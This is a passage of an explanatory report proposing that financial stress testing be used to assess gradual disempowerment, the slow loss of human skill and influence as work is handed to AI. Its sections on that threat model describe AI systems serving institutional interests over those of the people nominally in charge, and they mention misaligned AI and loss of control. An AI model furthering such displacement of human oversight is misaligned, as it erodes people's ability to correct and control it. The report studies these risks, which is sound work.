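# Macroprudential stress testing as a model for assessing slow systemic risk from AI

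## What is macroprudential stress testing, and which AI risk would it be used to assess?

Macroprudential stress testing is a method financial regulators use to estimate how a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, would affect the financial system as a whole. "Macroprudential" means concerned with the safety of that whole system, while "microprudential" supervision covers one firm at a time. Central banks widely adopted the method after the 2008 crisis. It appeals to people who study artificial intelligence (AI) because a regulator can use it without first estimating how likely the scenario is. Some of them fear a harm that could build up over years as people hand work and decisions to AI systems, without an accident to signal it, and the likelihood of such a harm is very hard to estimate. Using stress tests to assess this harm has been proposed,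 but the tests regulators have planned for AI so far deal mainly with other dangers.

### How sound banks failed together

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that owns assets worth 100 and owes 92 has capital of 8, so its assets can lose up to 8 in value and it can still repay its debts. Regulators set a minimum for capital, and a buffer is extra capital above that minimum for the bank to use up in bad times.

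Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked these figures bank by bank, and many of the banks that later failed or needed rescue had passed. The figures showed little about how similar the banks had become. Many owned securities backed by the same American mortgages. Economists call this a common exposure, meaning something many firms own or rely on, so that one fault or fall in value hits them all at once. Many banks also relied on short-term loans from one another, so distress at one spread to others through those links, a process called contagion.

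Suppose ten banks each have the balance sheet above, with 20 of the 100 in the same mortgage securities. If the securities lose a tenth of their value, each bank loses 2 and still has capital of 6, so a supervisor looking at any one of them would see a weakened but solvent firm. Each bank then prudently tries to sell its securities to cut its risk. One bank selling alone would hardly move the price, but ten selling together push it down by another third before any of them has sold much. Each bank's remaining 18 in securities falls to about 12, which wipes out its capital of 6.

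Crockett described this kind of trap in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000), eight years before the crisis, when he ran the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. He compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives each security separate and equal weight, while a macroprudential supervisor focuses on how the whole portfolio performs, which can mean letting a small bank fail and holding a large one to a stricter standard. Crockett also pointed out that risk grows during the good years, as debts pile up, but the usual indicators of risk are lowest near the peak, and the trigger for the reversal is essentially unpredictable. He therefore wanted authorities to measure the vulnerabilities that build up in an upswing instead of trying to predict when the downturn would come.

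G20 leaders endorsed the macroprudential approach in 2009. New bodies, including the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, took on monitoring systemic risk, which is the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than just one of its parts.

A stress test estimates how a severe but plausible scenario would affect a firm or a system. Bank supervisors run the scenario through each bank's accounts to see how much capital would remain. In the Bank of England's latest scenario, which Lyon (2026) described in June in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, world trade fractures, inflation soars and British output falls steeply. Supervisors can also run a reverse stress test, which starts from an institution's failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it (*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability,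 From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, 2026).

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The slow AI risk is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers to AI rather than a sudden takeover. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the fullest argument for this risk.

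It starts with the reasons institutions serve people. Some of these are explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice. But institutions also need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A company needs staff and customers. Until now, ideas have spread through human minds, and ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend not to last.

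AI systems then take over more of the labour and the thinking. This can happen without any AI seeking power and without a sudden jump in capabilities. Each handover can make sense for whoever makes it, but it also removes a reason for the institution to look after people. Explicit controls weaken as institutions need people less. For instance, people without wages have less to spend, so their choices as customers count for less. These losses reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters what voters and buyers want. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

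Kulveit describes the usual replies in a follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). One is that the state will redistribute income if people lose economic power. Another is that culture and democratic institutions will hold the state to account if it stops listening, and a third is that economics or government will correct culture if it drifts. He grants that each reply is reasonable alone, but the falling need for humans weakens all three systems together, so each reply relies more heavily on a system that is also weakening. Crockett made a similar complaint about bank supervision, that parts of a system can look sound individually and still fail together.

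Loss of skill adds another feedback loop. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which human deliberation comes to seem slow and expensive, institutions delegate more, and people lose the ability to judge through lack of practice, so they can no longer challenge the decisions they have delegated.

The main objection is that humans would still own the capital. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that human wages may vanish, but argues that humans will by default keep owning capital and will receive the income from it if AI systems do what their owners want. Heads of government and of AI companies would also keep their positions and could ask truthful AI advisers what is coming. As long as AI systems are not misaligned, meaning that they don't pursue aims their developers never intended,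 Davidson expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few humans and sees little reason for all humans to lose out. He guesses that all humans losing power after misalignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either concentrated power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit and his co-authors replied in the comments with what they called a very rough response. They expect AI systems inside an institution to follow the institution's interests, which differ from those of the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it takes or how the money is spent. They also argue that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and that someone who can no longer earn a wage has nothing to fall back on if the state stops. Buying power doesn't guarantee control over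 culture either, because whoever produces most of the culture shapes what buyers want. Another commenter objected that kings lost their powers through war and beheading, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of control. Davidson asked why officeholders would not see the change coming and reset the AI's goals. One answer was that rivals often fail to coordinate even when they see the danger, and that each may accept a bargain that leaves them rich for a century and then hands their domain to an AI.

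That disagreement depends on how well a few powerful people would notice what was happening and cooperate, and neither side has much evidence yet. Most people lose influence in both accounts, so who ends up with power matters less for designing a stress test than Davidson's claim that a slow problem gives society time to understand it and respond as it appears. If he is right, ordinary monitoring may be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns instead that subtle losses of human control might escape detection until people have already ceded authority. Credit booms are a reason to take this warning seriously, because there too the usual indicators look best when the danger is greatest.

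In a more recent critique from sociology, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people have responded to past technologies with strikes, bans, political movements and refusal. He thinks open social conflict over AI is a more likely disruption than a smooth decline, and does not conclude that AI is safe.

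### Three risks that need different tests

When people discuss AI and stability, they often conflate three risks: AI destabilizing financial markets, the sudden loss of an AI service, and the slow loss of human skill and influence.

Market disruption is the AI risk most familiar to regulators. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many AI agents reacting to similar information at once could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity, the ready money that markets depend on, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). AI can also disrupt markets without trading in them. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has warned that concentrated and intertwined investment in AI could end in a sharp correction, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. Existing stress tests suit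 these events fairly well because the losses are financial.

The sudden loss of a service is an operational event. Many firms now rely on the same few foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that other products and services run on, and an outage or attack could make one unavailable overnight. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific committee, gives the example of a failure in an AI system that runs a power grid or telecom network, which could paralyse digital payments and trading and so cause a financial crisis.

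People could slowly lose skills and influence even if the AI works well throughout. The harm would be that they can no longer do some things or make some decisions themselves.

Official work mainly covers markets and outages. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a test of AI's effect on finance. A month later, the Bank said it would include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes this as a test of how firms respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption. That scenario is closer to AI as a source of attacks than to a bank losing an AI system it depends on. Cecchetti and colleagues mention extreme societal dependency and loss of human control as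 possible consequences of future systems, but their main analysis concerns five established sources of financial trouble: liquidity mismatches, common exposures, interconnectedness, a lack of substitutes, and leverage.

### "Systemic risk" in finance and in European law

European lawmakers borrowed the term "systemic risk" from finance and changed its meaning. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) compares the definitions. The founding regulation of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. This definition focuses on how parts of the system interact, and the system can fail even if no single bank is remarkable.

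The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk at the level of individual models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be capable of spreading at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, lists four groups of systemic risk instead of giving a single definition. They are illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic debate and elections, and harm to public health, minors and well-being.

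Hacker and colleagues think the older platform law works better. A mediocre model can do systemic damage if enough institutions use it, and a model that falls behind the frontier can lose its "systemic" label even though people use it as before. They also think the market test is ill-suited to harms such as damage to democratic debate, and prefer to read "Union market" broadly enough to include fundamental rights. The code of practice accompanying the Act names four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

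Gradual disempowerment is hard to place in this scheme. Suppose thousands of public offices let their staff's judgement lapse while using cheap, middling models. That would be a textbook common exposure in the financial sense, but it might not count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, because it isn't specific to the most advanced models. AI dependence is the degree to which a service, firm or society could no longer do its work acceptably without an AI system or with a faulty one. A stress test of AI dependence needs to use the financial sense of systemic risk.

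### Why start from a scenario

The standard way to assess risk is to multiply. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk continuously, takes its definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its consequences, and writes the total as

$$R = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega)$$

where $\omega$ is one possible outcome, $L(\omega)$ the loss it would bring and $p(\omega)$ its probability. A flood with a 1% chance each year and a cost of £500 million adds £5 million a year to the sum. Nuclear engineers built a whole discipline on this idea. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recount, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a meltdown down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. The method assumes that analysts can broadly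 list the ways of failing in advance, and Jackson and colleagues consider that a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended use. Their own agenda covers misuse and parts of the loss-of-control problem, and leaves out matters such as the displacement of workers.

Nearly every term in the formula is hard to apply to gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a process with no single agent and no single defining event, so there is no dated event to serve as $\omega$. There is also no record of past cases to count frequencies from. The causes reinforce each other, so an analyst cannot estimate them separately and multiply the results, as one might for two independent pumps in a reactor.

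Some have still tried to treat disempowerment as an event with a probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as the permanent loss of meaningful human agency, and scores people's influence at a given time from 0 to 1, separately from the probability that they lose it for good. This definition is clear, but it requires that no realistic means of recovery remain, which observers could hardly confirm until it was too late to help. It also excludes mere dependence, which a supervisor might still be able to reduce. Others estimate the probability by judgement, without a record of past cases to base it on. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant cited gradual disempowerment among the reasons for estimating a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and 5% with practical, low-cost precautions.

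A stress tester drops $p(\omega)$, picks one outcome and asks how large $L$ would be. This is appealing for slow risks because the scenario can be sudden even if the weakness it exposes took years to form. Suppose a tax office has used AI to assess returns for eight years. Nobody can say how likely it is to lose the system next spring, but its managers can assume that it does and count how many staff remember how to assess a return by hand. A reverse test would start with an office that can no longer overrule its software and work back to the staffing and purchasing decisions that would lead there.

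Likelihood still matters, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are "plausible", and a government cannot work out how much to spend on avoiding a loss without some estimate of its probability. Withdrawing an AI system also reveals lost skill much better than lost influence, since an office could have excellent manual procedures and still follow the software's every recommendation. And if Jedlička is right, a scenario that runs for years would have to include the public's reaction, which might stop the dependence or cause a separate crisis.

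## How does a bank stress test turn a scenario into a verdict?

A bank stress test follows much the same steps in most countries. Supervisors write a scenario and estimate what it would do to each bank's loans and income. They find the lowest capital ratio the bank would reach and compare it with the hurdle rate, the ratio the bank must stay above throughout the scenario. Then they decide what, if anything, the bank has to do.

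### Writing the scenario

A scenario sets out how figures such as output, unemployment, house prices and interest rates would move over several years. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes its scenario as severe but plausible, and not what the Bank expects to happen.

The Bank judges whether a shock is plausible mainly by comparing it with past experience. It makes shocks larger where vulnerabilities have grown and smaller where risks have already materialised. In 2025, for instance, it assumed a milder fall in British commercial property prices than in its previous test, because prices had recently dropped. Adjusting shocks this way is a practical answer to Crockett's complaint about booms, because harsher scenarios make banks build up capital while the usual indicators still look good.

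### One bank, from start to verdict

The main measure in the test is the capital ratio:

$$\text{capital ratio} = \frac{\text{Common Equity Tier 1 capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}} \times 100\%$$

Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) is the strongest kind of capital, mostly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a weight that reflects how risky it is and adding up the results.

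A hypothetical bank has £60 billion of mortgages, £30 billion of business loans, £5 billion of credit-card debt and £25 billion of government bonds and cash. In this example, mortgages count for a quarter of their value, business loans and card debt count in full, and bonds and cash count for nothing, so the bank's risk-weighted assets are 15 + 30 + 5 = £50 billion. It has £6.5 billion of capital, so its capital ratio is 13%. Its hurdle rate is 8%.

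In the scenario, a recession costs the bank 1.5% of its mortgages, 9% of its business loans and 18% of its card debt. These rates are close to those for American banks in the Federal Reserve's latest test, reported in *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026). The losses come to 0.9 + 2.7 + 0.9 = £4.5 billion, most of it in the first two years. The bank still earns some income after paying its costs, and it stops paying dividends. The example ignores tax.

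| £ billion | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income after costs | | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Loan losses | | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Capital at year end | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 50 | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Capital ratio | 13.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 8.8% |

The bank finishes above its hurdle rate but fails the test, because its ratio fell to 7.0% in year 2 and its lenders might not have waited for the recovery. To stay at 8% that year, it needed £4.32 billion of capital (8% of £54 billion), but it had only £3.8 billion. The supervisors would therefore tell it to add about £520 million of capital before any recession comes.

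Most of the fall in the ratio comes from lost capital. The rest comes from a rise in risk-weighted assets, because loans get higher risk weights as borrowers weaken. If risk-weighted assets had stayed at £50 billion, the ratio's low point would have been 7.6%.

The bank could also pass without raising capital. If it cut its business lending by about £6.5 billion, more than a fifth, its risk-weighted assets in year 2 would fall to £47.5 billion and its ratio would be 8%. One bank could do this without much harm, but if every bank did it, businesses would struggle to borrow and the recession would deepen. The Bank of England therefore makes banks assume they keep lending to creditworthy households and businesses, and in its 2025 scenario lending to the British economy grows by more than 6.5% over five years. This assumption is a large part of what makes the test macroprudential, since a bank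 has to survive without making things worse for everyone else.

### Where the loss estimates come from

Supervisors can ask banks to estimate their own losses, or supervisors can make the estimates themselves. Banks know their borrowers best, but they have reasons to make optimistic estimates. The Bank of England compares the banks' projections with its own analysis and adjusts them. It also reviews the banks' planned responses, such as cutting bonuses or costs, and rejects those they could not realistically carry out. The Federal Reserve (2026) runs its own models on data the banks supply, and it has proposed disclosing more about how those models work.

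Losses can rise faster than the severity of the scenario. Most British mortgages are for less than 70% of the home's value, so if a borrower defaults after a 28% fall in house prices, the bank can usually recover most of what it is owed by selling the home. Once prices have fallen by more than about 30%, many loans lose that protection. The Bank of England estimated that a fall 10 percentage points deeper than the 28% in its 2025 scenario would roughly double mortgage losses. A supervisor who tested only the milder fall and scaled up the result in proportion would badly underestimate losses in the harsher one.

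### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors began a simultaneous review of the country's 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. Bernanke (2009) described the process in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as Federal Reserve chairman four days after the results came out. The banks first estimated their own losses and earnings under two scenarios, the consensus forecast and a deeper recession. More than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks checking the estimates and correcting those that were too optimistic.

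The supervisors had given the banks ranges of loss rates as a guide, such as 21% to 28% on subprime mortgages (home loans to the riskiest borrowers) in the deeper recession. According to the Federal Reserve's report on the results, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in that scenario. The loss rate on their loans would be 9.1%, higher than American banks had suffered in any two years since 1920, including the Great Depression.

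All 19 banks already met the legal minimums for capital. The supervisors also wanted them to be able to keep lending through the deeper recession, so they set two thresholds for the end of 2010. Tier 1 capital, a broad measure that includes some preferred shares, had to be above 6% of risk-weighted assets, and common equity had to be above 4%. Nearly all the banks had enough Tier 1 capital, but ten had too little common equity. Their combined shortfall was $185 billion, measured at the end of 2008. By May 2009, asset sales, changes to their capital and better earnings than the supervisors had assumed had covered $110 billion of this, which left $75 billion to raise. The banks had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009) reported that the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity by November.

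Bernanke thought investors had lost confidence partly because they could not tell how large the losses might be. Supervisors normally keep the results of bank examinations secret, but this time they published estimates for each bank, so investors could see which ones needed capital and how much. Publishing a bad result was much safer because the US Treasury had promised to supply capital to banks that could not raise enough privately.

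It is hard to say how much of the calm came from the test, because the government had already expanded its guarantees of bank debts and put capital into many banks. Bernanke called the first signs encouraging, since several banks planned to issue long-term debt without a government guarantee. But he said it would be some time before anyone could judge whether the test had worked.

### The latest British and American results

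The latest full results from the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve (2026) come from quite different scenarios.

| | Bank of England, 2025 | Federal Reserve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 7 | 32 |
| Length of scenario | 5 years | 9 quarters |
| Fall in output | 5% | 4.6% |
| Peak unemployment | 8.5% | 10% |
| Fall in house prices | 28% | 30% |
| Interest rates | Central bank's rate rises to 8% | Three-month Treasury rate falls to 0.1% |
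| Projected losses | £112 billion on loans | $708 billion on loans and other positions |
| Combined capital ratio at start | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| Combined capital ratio at low point | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Minimum ratio | 6.2% | 4.5% |

Every bank stayed above its minimum in both tests. The lowest ratio in the American test was 6.7%, at First Citizens. In the British test, Barclays had the narrowest margin, with a low point of 9.3% against a minimum of 7.2%. Loan losses lowered the British banks' combined ratio by 3.3 percentage points and trading losses lowered it by another 2.0, while income after expenses raised it by 3.3.

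Neither test led to immediate demands for more capital. The Bank of England required no bank to strengthen its position, although it uses the results as one of several inputs when it sets buffers. In the US, the results normally help set each bank's buffer for the following year. But in February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to leave those buffers unchanged until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models, so the 2026 test changed no bank's requirement.

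Deloitte, a consultancy, argues that changes to the British test made it less severe. The combined ratio fell by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 in the 2019 test, and the Bank judged the banks against their legal minimums instead of a higher hurdle rate. The Bank made the changes because a newer accounting standard makes banks record expected losses earlier. Without the changes, it said, capital requirements would have risen even though the banks' total losses were the same.

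The lower hurdle rate did not affect the outcome in 2025, because every bank also stayed above the higher rate that the Bank plans to use in future. Even a fall of 5.2 percentage points would have left the combined ratio at 9.3%, above the planned 7.8%, though one or two banks might have come close to that rate. But a supervisor who chooses both the scenario and the hurdle rate can make a test easier in two ways, and few outsiders can tell how much difference each one makes.

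### Banks that passed and then failed

A pass means only that a bank would survive the scenario tested. In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks, and both Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. By November, the cost of supporting Ireland's banks had pushed the government into an international rescue. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the next European test in July 2011 and needed a state rescue that October. Its capital looked adequate, but it relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and lenders pulled back as the euro-area debt crisis worsened.

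Dexia failed largely because it lacked liquidity, a problem that a test of capital can miss. Bernanke had acknowledged a similar gap in the American test of 2009, which did not cover liquidity, operational or reputational risks. He wanted banks to examine those risks in their own stress tests.

A supervisor can also choose the wrong scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve had not yet included the bank in its annual stress test. Including it might not have helped, because short-term interest rates stayed close to zero in the 2022 scenario. Rates fall in the American scenario for 2026 but rise sharply in the British one, so a bank could do well in one test despite a weakness that only the other would reveal.

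### Starting from the damage

To run a reverse stress test, the managers of the invented bank might start with a bad outcome, such as a ratio of 8% in year 2, which means capital of £4.32 billion. The bank began with £6.5 billion and earned £1.5 billion over the two years, so losses of about £3.7 billion would reduce its capital to that level. Those losses are about an eighth smaller than the bank's losses by then in the recession above. The managers would then look for events that could cause such losses, and might find one their regulator had not considered, such as the collapse of an industry to which the bank has lent heavily.

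In a 2026 reverse stress test, the European Central Bank (ECB) required each of 110 euro-area banks to design a geopolitical scenario that would cut the bank's CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points (ECB, *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, 2026). That is a heavy loss but not a failure, and it is slightly worse than the typical loss in years when European banking sectors lost capital. The banks could not assume any new government support.

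The banks' scenarios included wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and interrupted energy supplies, and about a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. Some banks needed far larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB pointed out that a bank needing an implausibly large shock might be very safe, or might have models that respond too weakly to adverse conditions. It also found that many banks planned similar emergency measures, which could work less well if all the banks took them at once.

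### Tests without a pass mark

That problem is hard to see when supervisors examine one bank at a time. An exploratory exercise is a stress test run to learn how a system would behave, with no pass mark for individual firms. The Bank of England's current exercise covers private markets, where funds and other investors buy and lend to companies outside the public stock and bond markets. These markets have grown quickly, and the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) notes that they have not been through a broad economic downturn at their present size.

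Lyon reports that 46 firms volunteered, including the asset managers Ares and Carlyle and banks such as Goldman Sachs and Barclays. In the five-year scenario, inflation and the Bank's interest rate both reach 7%, share prices fall by 35% and AI disrupts software companies faster than before. The firms must show the Bank how they would respond. Supervisors can then compare the responses and look for plans that cannot all succeed, such as ten firms each expecting to sell assets to the other nine.

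A pass-or-fail test gives supervisors a clear reason to make a bank raise capital, but they first need a measure and a threshold that most people accept. They can run an exploratory exercise without either, which is one reason they have used such exercises for climate change. But firms may learn about a serious weakness from an exploratory exercise and do nothing about it. A first test of AI dependence would probably have to be exploratory, because there is no agreed equivalent of the capital ratio for a hospital or tax office that relies on AI.

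### Six things a test needs

To reach a verdict and act on it, supervisors need the six things in the table below. The last column lists a proposed counterpart for each in a test of AI dependence. It includes fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, procedures and substitute systems that can keep a service going without its usual AI.

| Requirement | In a bank test | In a test of AI dependence (proposed) |
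|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A deep recession | The loss or malfunction of a widely used AI model after years of growing reliance on it |
| Record of exposures | Each bank's loans and investments | A register of which services use which AI models, and for what |
| Model of how harm spreads | Estimates of loan losses and of the effects of firms selling assets together | Estimates of how the failure of one service would disrupt others |
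| Buffer | Capital | Fallback capacity |
| Threshold | The hurdle rate | The longest interruption or largest drop in quality that the public could bear |
| Authority | A central bank or bank supervisor | A public body that can order an organisation to rebuild its fallback capacity |

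## Does dependence on AI build up the way credit does?

Dependence on AI can build up over years of good service, much as debt builds up over years of rising prices. But a credit boom usually ends in a bust that brings debt back down, whereas dependence on AI may never fall. Dependence is also harder to measure, because supervisors can add up what people owe but would have to infer how badly people would cope without AI.

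### The two dimensions of systemic risk

Claudio Borio, Crockett's colleague at the Bank for International Settlements, developed the macroprudential idea over the following decade. In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003), he argued that bank-by-bank supervision treats risk as coming from outside. He thought that risk was partly "endogenous", meaning that banks create some of it through their combined actions.

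*Implementing a macroprudential framework* (Borio, 2010) divides systemic risk into two dimensions. The time dimension is how risk in the whole system grows and shrinks over the years. The cross-sectional dimension is how institutions share that risk at a given moment, through similar holdings and links to one another.

Risk grows over time because rising prices make more borrowing look safe. Suppose a family owes £160,000 on a house worth £200,000, or 80% of its value. House prices rise by a quarter, so the house is worth £250,000 and the same debt is only 64% of its value. The bank can lend the family another £40,000, which brings the debt back to 80%. Many families borrow more in this way, and some of the money goes into property and pushes prices up again. If prices then fall back to where they began, the family owes £200,000 on a house worth £200,000.

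Like Crockett, Borio warned that the system "looks strongest precisely when it is most vulnerable". He thought stress tests had added to policymakers' complacency before 2008 because they started from healthy-looking figures and could not generate enough simulated damage from them. A test of AI dependence could go wrong in the same way if it started from how well services run today.

At a given point in time, banks that are too small to matter individually can matter as a group if they have similar holdings. Borio's example is the American banking crisis of the Great Depression, which did not start with the largest banks.

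He also warned against looking for one measure of both dimensions. Unusually fast growth in credit and asset prices can signal a crisis years ahead, but it doesn't show which banks contribute most to the risk. Measures built from market prices can rank the banks, but they make risk look low during a boom. The same problem would arise with AI. A supplier's market share helps show who would lose service if it failed tomorrow, but not whether its customers are losing the ability to manage without it.

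### How delegation could feed on itself

The AI counterpart of a credit boom would be a feedback loop. As an organisation delegates more work to AI, its staff lose skill through lack of practice, and managers see less reason to train newcomers in tasks the software already does reliably. Going back to the old way becomes slower and more expensive, so the AI looks better by comparison and the organisation delegates even more.

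Suppose an office needs 40 caseworkers to do its work by hand. It adopts a reliable AI system and stops hiring caseworkers, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year. If the office has to return to manual work, each experienced caseworker can train one newcomer a year, so the number of trained people can double every year.

| Years since hiring stopped | Caseworkers left | Years needed to get back to 40 |
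|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 24 | 1 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 2 | 5 |

The office's results would show none of this, because the AI does the work well throughout. Recovery time grows slowly for decades, until the last caseworker leaves and nobody is left to teach new ones. The table's estimates are also optimistic, because they assume that people who have barely handled a case in years can still do the work and teach it.

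The office could avoid the wait by hiring trained people, but only if other offices have kept training them. If every office stopped around the same time, there would be nobody to hire, just as ten banks cannot all find buyers for the same securities at once. How hard it is to go back therefore depends partly on what everyone else has done, which makes the risk endogenous in Borio's sense. An outage might have an outside cause, but the damage would depend on how much work people had already handed over to AI.

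There is some evidence for the start of the loop. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), an ECB special feature published in November, drew on usage data from the AI company Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), automation, where the AI does a task itself instead of helping a person do it, rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions on Anthropic's Claude.ai in January 2025 to 39% that August. The figures cover one product and are more than a year old, and the rise could reflect a change in who was using it.

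The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a more recent British survey in October, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered the full set of questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Most of this use still supported human decisions. Some 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Many financial firms are therefore delegating tasks to AI, but so far people still make most of the sensitive decisions.

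There is much less evidence that financial staff are losing skills. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's note on a global survey, mentions "collective forgetting" of how to step in manually as a key risk, but nobody in the survey had measured a loss of skill.

### Many users, few suppliers

Many organisations rely on the same few AI models, which creates a cross-sectional risk like that of banks holding the same securities. Most of them reach those models through a few cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The cloud companies depend on a few chip designers and, for the most advanced chips, largely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. A cloud outage can stop a service within minutes, whereas a halt in chip production would do its damage over months, as firms ran short of machines.

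Two banks can reduce their common exposure by lending to different industries, but using AI for different tasks gives less protection. EconoTimes reported Weistroffer's finding that the same technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it differently. If a bank scores loans, an insurer drafts letters and a hospital summarises patient records with the same model, an outage stops all three. Different uses do help against some faults, such as an error in how the model judges credit, which would harm the bank but might not affect the hospital.

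British regulators have asked financial firms about AI several times since 2022, and according to the firms' answers, reliance on outside suppliers is growing. The 2024 cloud figure in this table comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Most of the figures on outside suppliers come from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

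| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that came from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| The same share among systems firms rated highly material | – | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of reported cloud services | – | 73% | 79% |

The trend is less certain than it looks, because different firms answered each time and the scope of the survey changed. The cloud category, for example, also included other computing services in 2026.

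The three largest model suppliers accounted for 44% of the outside model providers that firms reported in 2024. This figure is probably out of date, because foundation models made up 17% of uses in that survey, while generative AI, a similar but not identical category, made up 56% of systems in 2026.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a newer global survey, instead measured the share of financial firms that use each supplier. It found that 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. Since 76 and 57 add up to 133, at least 33% of firms must use both OpenAI and Google. That is mildly reassuring, because a firm with two suppliers may be able to move work from one to the other. But it may use one for writing software and the other for answering customers, and have no plan for switching between them. Of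 the regulators in the survey, 48% also used OpenAI, so an outage there could affect some supervisors and the firms they oversee at the same time.

Firms may not know which exposures they share. Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents to the British survey claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from outside, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Most relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. A bank that buys software from three vendors to spread its risk could easily miss that all three run on the same model. Cecchetti and colleagues make the related point that supervisors probably cannot fully observe exposures that reach a firm through its clients' clients.

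Finance is ahead of most of the economy in adopting AI. About 20% of enterprises in the European Union used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to Eurostat figures cited by EconoTimes. Concentration is a concern outside finance too. In the foreword to the *Financial Stability Review* (2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić warned that heavy reliance on a few suppliers was adding to operational risk at public authorities as well as private firms.

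### Why use is not dependence

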